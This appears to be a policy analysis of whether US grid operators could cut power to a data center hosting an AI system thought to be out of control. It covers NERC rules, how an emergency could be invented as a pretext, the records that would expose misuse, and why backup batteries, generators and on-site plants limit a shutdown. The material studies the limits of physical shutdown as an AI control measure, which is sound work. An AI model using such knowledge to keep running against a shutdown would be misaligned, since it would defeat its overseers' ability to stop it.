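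Suppose a state official calls the utility on a mild afternoon when the grid has ample reserves. She believes that an AI system at the data center is out of control and asks the utility to open the breaker.

Nobody can order this cut under NERC's standards. There is no Emergency, and the official is not operating personnel, so her request is not an Operating Instruction. The utility has no duty to comply, so it can decline. The same is true of the regional grid operator if she asks its staff instead.

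A utility that complied anyway would probably violate its tariff, the published terms on which it serves customers. State rules and tariffs usually let a utility disconnect a customer for reasons such as unpaid bills or unsafe wiring, often after notice, but they don't normally list danger from a customer's software as a reason. The data center's owner could complain to the state utility commission or sue.

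A federal violation is harder to identify because neither TOP-001 nor IRO-001 expressly forbids an unnecessary instruction. If a regional operator passed the official's request to the utility as an ordinary command, the utility would have to comply unless it had a ground for refusing. It could cite its legal duty to serve the customer, but only if the dispatcher knew that the command had nothing to do with the grid. The regional operator might violate its own FERC-approved tariff, and it would violate TOP-001 or IRO-001 if the sudden loss of 300 MW of demand endangered the system. If the disconnection did not endanger the system, NERC might have no clear basis for a penalty.

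California utilities shut off power to some areas in dangerous weather, even when the grid has plenty of electricity, because their own equipment could start a wildfire. These shutoffs support the idea that a utility may disconnect customers for safety, but not that it may disconnect a particular customer because of how that customer uses the electricity.

The owner's consent would remove most of these problems. A company that had lost control of its system could ask the utility to disconnect its data center, much as Oncor's chief executive had his own house cut off in 2021. The dispatcher would still have to coordinate the switching with the transmission operator, since a sudden drop of 300 MW affects everyone else on the grid.

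A state could also pass a law that gives an official this power, and the official would then not need to call the disconnection load shedding. Section 215 preserves the states' authority over the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service, as long as their actions don't conflict with a NERC standard. If NERC or an affected party objected, FERC would have 90 days to decide whether there was a conflict and could suspend the state's action in the meantime.

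Other legal powers might apply directly to such a facility. They include the Energy Department's emergency orders, the "grid security emergency" provision in the U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security*, and local building codes that let officials disconnect utilities to remove an immediate hazard to life.

### The emergency is a pretext

An official who can't get the site disconnected openly might ask a grid operator to invent an emergency, either a shortage across the region or a problem on the local network.

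Declaring a false shortage would be a poor way to disconnect one data center. An alert alone disconnects nobody, and Texas utilities divide the cuts in an EEA 3 by fixed shares. If the data center's utility has a 5 percent share, ERCOT would have to order 6,000 MW of load shedding across the state to get 300 MW from that utility. The utility might then cut the 300 MW from neighborhoods and leave the data center on.

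Faking a shortage would also be hard. Power plant owners, neighboring grids and customers with interruptible contracts would all receive calls about a shortage that their own instruments and market prices didn't show.

A local problem would be much easier to fake. Suppose the transmission operator reports that one more failure would overload a line near the data center, and that only a cut at the site's substation will relieve it. The order needs no alert and covers one location, as real orders of this kind do. The utility may doubt the claim, but Entergy also doubted MISO's order in New Orleans and shed the load anyway. In that case the two companies' models genuinely disagreed, and a utility that received a false order would have no quick way to distinguish it from such a disagreement.

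The utility could refuse if it knew the claim was false, because state law would then protect the customer, but suspicion alone would not be enough. In practice, it would probably open the breaker first and investigate afterward, as the standards encourage.

People who invented an emergency would take a greater legal risk than an operator who simply granted an official's request. A coordinator may declare an alert only for an actual or potential energy emergency. "Potential" covers an honest forecast that turns out wrong, but not a shortage the coordinator knows doesn't exist. To fake an overload, staff would have to falsify or misdescribe the results of a network assessment. They might also have to repeat the lie in a report to the federal government, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

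### How far does operators' discretion go?

A lawyer could defend a selective cut on several grounds. TOP-001 and IRO-001 give operators a broad duty to act. NERC's definition of an Emergency covers failures that "could" harm reliability, so an operator can act on a danger that never materializes. EOP-011 doesn't rank customers, and the local utility chooses the circuits. Orders may have to take effect within minutes, which leaves no time for anyone outside the control rooms to review them.

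The penalties also favor shedding load over waiting. An operator who waits too long and causes a cascade has violated the standards and blacked out a region, while shedding 300 MW that later proves unnecessary inconveniences one customer, and NERC will usually accept a reasonable judgment made under pressure. This makes sense for protecting a grid, because a needless hour-long outage does far less damage than a collapse. However, the same deference can also protect an operator with a secret motive.

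But this discretion applies only to protecting the grid from a threat. It lets an operator decide when to cut load, how much to cut and which circuits to use, but it gives the operator no authority to cut load for another purpose.

The discretion also narrows when an order names one site, because the utility then has a reason to check whether state law or its tariff forbids cutting that site's power. In a related decision, FERC rejected PJM's plan partly because PJM would have dictated which retail customers to curtail.

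Equal-treatment rules apply at several levels. State laws cover how a utility treats its retail customers. Under section 215, FERC can approve a reliability standard only if it is "not unduly discriminatory or preferential", so NERC couldn't easily write a standard aimed at one company. Regional operators such as PJM must also follow their FERC-approved tariffs. If a tariff conflicts with a reliability standard, section 215 requires the operator to keep following the tariff until FERC finds the conflict and orders a change, so PJM couldn't set its tariff aside simply by invoking its duty to protect the grid.

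These replies are strong against a cut unrelated to the grid, but weaker when a real emergency exists and the operator has mixed motives, because the emergency gives the operator a lawful reason for nearly everything it did. An official who wanted a particular data center off would do best to wait for a real shortage and persuade the utility to start there. This might never be detected as a violation of the law, but the official could not control when the cut happened or how long it lasted.

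### What would expose misuse

Grid control rooms normally record their calls. NERC's communication rules require a person who receives an oral instruction in an emergency to repeat it, so an order to disconnect a named site would be on the recording at least twice, in two people's voices. Entergy could reconstruct the New Orleans event almost minute by minute, including the words MISO used.

Operator logs provide a second record of when staff noticed a problem, what they did about it and when they restored power. Investigators can compare the logs with measurements of voltage, frequency and line flows. If the control room saved its network model, they can also run the assessment again. A false claim of an overload would have to match data from equipment that other companies own.

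TOP-001 requires companies to keep voice recordings and operator logs for at least 90 days, unless an auditor tells them to keep particular items for longer. The recording may therefore be gone by the time of a routine audit a year later. A mobile phone call between an official and a utility executive might never have been recorded.

Alerts are more public. Reliability coordinators notify one another of each Energy Emergency Alert, and operators such as ERCOT and PJM post theirs online, along with demand data. Outsiders can check a claimed shortage against these data. Grid frequency is a less reliable guide, because it can be nearly normal during a legitimate cut. A local overload would be the most plausible pretext, and it requires no alert, so outsiders might have no posted alert to check.

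A utility or grid operator that sheds 100 MW or more of firm load under its emergency policy must report this to the Energy Department on Form DOE-417, normally within an hour. The report includes the area, the megawatts lost and the number of customers affected. NERC's reporting standard, EOP-004, uses the same 100 MW threshold.

The number of customers listed in a utility's report would help reveal a selective cut. The filing for Austin's 2021 outages listed more than 200,000. A report of 300 MW and one customer could not describe a rotating outage, and readers would want to know why the utility had chosen that customer. However, a 90 MW data center would fall below the reporting threshold. A utility might also argue that the load-shedding criterion didn't apply because it had disconnected the site under its tariff rather than its emergency policy.

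*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* lists several ways NERC and its regional bodies can follow up: audits, spot checks, self-certifications, self-reports, investigations, periodic data submittals and complaints. Complaints may matter most here because a 300 MW customer has detailed meter records, engineers who can read them and a great deal of money at stake, while a household rarely knows whether its turn in a rotating outage was fair.

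A complaint to FERC wouldn't restore the power quickly. Under the U.S. Code, FERC can act on a complaint and can order compliance when a company is about to violate a standard, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A NERC penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. The facility's owner might get a faster result from a state commission or a court if it could show that the grid was in no danger.

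Secrecy could delay even that. The government never published its June export-control directive, and Perez notes that it still hasn't stated the directive's legal basis. An official citing national security could ask a utility to stay silent too, and the utility might then struggle to explain the outage to its customer or its regulator.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let a company contest a shutdown order, whereas EOP-011 gives a disconnected customer no such appeal. Under the Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the reasons for the order.

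## Would cutting grid power stop the facility?

A utility controls only the grid power to a data center, and most large data centers also have batteries and generators on site. Opening the utility's breaker would shut down a cryptocurrency mine at once and interrupt many AI training runs, but an ordinary cloud data center would probably keep working until its fuel ran out.

### How precisely can a utility cut off one site?

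A small data center may share a feeder with shops and houses, so the utility can't disconnect it without cutting off the neighbors too.

A large data center usually has its own substation on the high-voltage network. In Virginia, the electric cooperative NOVEC has requested a new substation, Hera, for a 300 MW data center campus, to be connected at 230 kV by the end of 2031 (PJM, 2025). PJM's *Dominion Local Plan* (2025) includes a request for another 230 kV connection to serve a data center. At a substation like Hera, a dispatcher could disconnect the campus without cutting power to anyone else. A few miles away, Dominion wants a third transformer at its Atlas substation because demand in the surrounding area is growing. Shutting down Atlas would probably black out many customers.

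The number of breakers a dispatcher must open depends on how many lines reach the site. Utilities often supply a large customer from two directions so that it keeps power if one line is out, and the dispatcher then has to disconnect both supplies to cut the site's grid power.

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) puts the biggest new sites at 500 MW to 1.5 GW each. At that size, even a perfectly targeted cut may be too big. If a utility needs to shed 200 MW and its only option is a breaker that carries 1,000 MW, it sheds five times what it needs to. NERC's voluntary guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), suggests dividing a large site into blocks that operators can switch off separately. It also recommends live metering, because a data center's demand may not follow the daily pattern of other customers.

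### What happens inside after the breaker opens

In a typical large data center, a transformer steps the incoming power down to roughly 11 to 15 kV for distribution around the buildings. More transformers reduce it to about 400 volts for the server racks. The backup generators connect at the 11 to 15 kV level, so they can still feed the same internal network after the utility opens a breaker at its substation.

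Servers would shut down before a backup engine could start, so most sites also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that takes over almost instantly when grid voltage fails. NERC's *Incident Review*, its report on the 2024 event in Virginia, describes central units of 2 to 5 MW and much smaller ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. A 300 MW site with central units would need 60 to 150 of them, not counting spares. Another design uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over.

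The batteries only have to last until the generators are running. Meier and colleagues list how long batteries commonly last at each type of site. Those times are shown below, along with what would probably happen after grid power is cut.

| Type of site | Battery time for the computers | Backup generation | Likely result of losing grid power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale (very large, usually one company) | 1 to 2 minutes | Yes | Computers keep running |
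| Cloud, or space rented to many customers | 5 minutes | Yes | Computers keep running |
| Serving financial companies | 10 to 15 minutes | Yes | Computers keep running |
| AI training | Often none | Usually | Computers stop, then resume if the generators can carry them |
| Cryptocurrency mining | None | None | Computers stop until grid power returns |

Elsewhere in the same report, Meier and colleagues say that batteries may last only seconds to tens of seconds. The difference hardly matters if the site's generators start, but if they fail, it determines whether staff have time for an orderly shutdown of the computers.

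Once a site has moved to its generators, it usually stays on them for at least 20 to 30 minutes because the engines have a minimum running time. The generators must also power the cooling equipment, which can use 30 to 40 percent of an older data center's electricity. If the cooling equipment and its backups fail, the computers must shut down even if they still have power.

AI training is the important exception. Many training centers have no batteries for their computing equipment because the software regularly saves a copy of its progress, called a checkpoint. When the power fails, the computers stop and the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is at most half an hour of work if the software saves every half hour. Training runs have to handle interruptions anyway. According to Meier and colleagues, a single failed machine can stop a whole run, and the job may stop and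 restart itself tens of times a day.

A power cut would therefore stop a training run more quickly than it would stop a cloud service, but the run could resume as soon as the site had power again from any source. If several data centers were sharing the run, the others would pause too, though the owner might then restart it without the site that had lost power.

### How long can the generators run?

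Diesel generators run for as long as the site has fuel. A large generator burns very roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a road tanker carries about 9,000 gallons. On those assumptions, sites of different sizes would need these daily deliveries to run at full power:

| Demand of the site | Diesel per day | Tanker loads per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 50,000 gallons | 6 |
| 300 MW | 504,000 gallons | 56 |
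| 1,000 MW | 1,680,000 gallons | 187 |

A 30 MW site could plausibly keep running for weeks if the roads were open and suppliers had fuel. A 300 MW site would need a fuel truck about every 26 minutes, day and night, which would be hard to arrange at short notice.

Suppose the 300 MW site stores about a million gallons of fuel. Without deliveries, it would lose power after two days. But its staff could make the fuel last six days by switching off the less important computers to reduce demand to 100 MW. Generators that burn natural gas from a pipeline can run for as long as the gas flows.

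A site whose generators can't carry its full demand would have to shut down the equipment they can't power by the time the batteries ran out.

Grid operators expect large customers to be able to switch to backup generation quickly. According to ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, PJM's warning of July 2, 2026 would have required them to be prepared to do so within 15 minutes. PJM never took that step during the heat wave.

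### Sites with their own power plants

Some data centers have a full-scale power plant on site or next door. If such a data center has no grid connection, the utility has no breaker to open, and load shedding can't affect it.

If the plant and the data center share a grid connection, the result depends on which breaker opens. For example, a site with a 300 MW data center and a 500 MW gas plant running at full output sends 200 MW to the grid. Opening the shared connection during a shortage would deprive the grid of those 200 MW and leave the plant still powering the data center. Opening a breaker between the plant and the data center would free another 300 MW for other customers, if the lines could carry it. NERC advises operators to consider this kind of generation when they plan load shedding.

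A data center cut off together with its plant would still need that plant to run without the grid's help. On a large grid, thousands of generators adjust together as demand changes. Alone, the plant would have to match every change in the data center's demand, which swings sharply during AI training. If the plant couldn't keep up, its frequency would drift until protective relays shut it down. Keeping up would be even harder for a wind farm, because its output also depends on the weather. Even at full output, Goodnight Wind could supply only about half the combined demand of its two planned data centers.

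Disconnecting only the data center carries a different risk. The plant suddenly has to send all its power through the grid connection, and weak local lines may not be able to carry it. The generators then speed up and can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. NERC's guideline includes a simulation in which several generators fall out of step after a data center trips offline and quickly returns.

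### Why losing a large customer disturbs the grid

When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, supply exceeds demand and frequency rises. The formula for losing a power plant applies with the sign reversed. On a grid whose rotors store 200,000 MW·s of energy, a sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand makes frequency rise at first by 0.15 Hz per second.

Voltage also rises. Heavily loaded lines lower voltage, and utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise it. If the load disappears, the capacitors keep voltage elevated until a relay or an operator switches them off.

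Operators cut load during a shortage to raise the grid's frequency, but the same cut on a mild day with enough generation would disturb the grid. Meier and colleagues warn that a large enough cut could trip generators on high frequency and, in an extreme case, start a cascade. Operators who planned to disconnect a 1,000 MW site could reduce the danger by first lowering generation and voltage, then opening the site's breakers in stages. They could not do this in Virginia in 2024 and 2026 because the data centers disconnected without warning.

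### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in an area with many data centers. An arrestor protects a line from voltage surges, and this one caused a permanent short circuit when it broke. (Some accounts blame a lightning strike, but NERC attributes the event to the failed device.)

Protective relays disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, because most short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves. The damage was permanent, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. During each one, local voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

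After a single dip that short, most of the data centers would have switched to their batteries and then returned to the grid. But many sites had controls that count voltage dips, and three dips within a minute typically move a site to backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment. The grid lost around 1,500 MW of load in total, all of it from data centers and none of it disconnected by utility equipment.

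According to *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026), the sites behaved this way because their owners had set the controls to suit a voltage curve that the computer industry uses to protect servers. The curve was not designed to keep the grid stable. The paper also tests a remedy from Verrus, a data center company that employs several of the paper's authors. In a simulation of the 2024 dips, a site with a large, coordinated battery system returned to its normal power draw within 100 milliseconds of the voltage recovering.

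Operators in Virginia switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. NERC's review found that neither frequency nor voltage rose enough to threaten reliability, though it warned that bigger losses of load could. The Data Center Dynamics headline *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* makes the event sound closer to disaster than the review does. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025.

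### Virginia, July 2026

A much bigger loss came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Dominion's preliminary slides, published with *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), suggest that badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The relays again worked correctly, and automatic equipment again tried in vain to restore the line.

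The data centers disconnected from the grid in two waves. The first, of 2,970 MW, came 24 seconds after the line first tripped, and the second, of 1,099 MW, came 67 seconds later. Voltage rose as the first group disconnected, and PJM attributes the second wave to that rise. The last attempt to restore the line failed ten seconds before the second wave and may also have contributed. If PJM is right, a utility that abruptly disconnected a very large site could also cause some neighboring sites to drop off the grid.

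| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time to restore balance | Frequency normal in about 4 minutes | PJM back within its limit in 9 minutes |
| Return of the data centers | 1,260 MW stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

Demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute. Operators reduced generation, and within four minutes Dominion had also switched on two voltage-lowering devices called reactors. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago.

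PJM said the grid suffered no significant reliability impact, whereas Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) says the fault threatened to destabilize the region. The frequency data fit PJM's milder description better. But PJM belongs to the large Eastern Interconnection, which absorbed much of the disturbance. On the example grid with 200,000 MW·s of stored energy, losing 3,800 MW of demand would initially raise frequency by 0.57 Hz per second, nearly four times as fast as in the 1,000 MW case.

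One data center also fed current back into the damaged line three times, according to Dominion's slides. A utility that isolates a site with running generators has to guard against this because a crew could be repairing a line that should be dead.

### What a disconnection order can achieve

In both incidents, the data centers moved their equipment to backup power, and the grid lost as much demand as it would have in a large load shed. NERC and PJM measured grid demand, so their figures don't show how many computers stopped. But many sites evidently kept running, some for hours. NERC treats a switch to backup generation as equivalent to load shedding in its effect on the grid.

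Load shedding therefore fully achieves the grid operator's purpose even if the data center keeps running on its own generators, because the power it was drawing from the grid is now available to other customers. The operator has no reason to also order the generators shut down, and under the current NERC standards it can't give the data center such an order.

Someone has to act on the customer's side of the connection to switch off the equipment. The owner's staff can shut down the computers or stop the generators. If they refuse, an official would need separate legal authority to enter the site and do it, or to stop fuel deliveries and wait for the diesel to run out. The 300 MW site, with two days of diesel at full load, could run for six days if the staff cut the load to 100 MW.

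Cutting grid power would still stop a cryptocurrency mine for as long as the breaker stayed open, and it would halt a training center that had no generators able to run its computers. If the generators could run only some of the computers, the owner would have to give up part of the computing, but could choose which part and move some of the work to a data center on another utility's lines.
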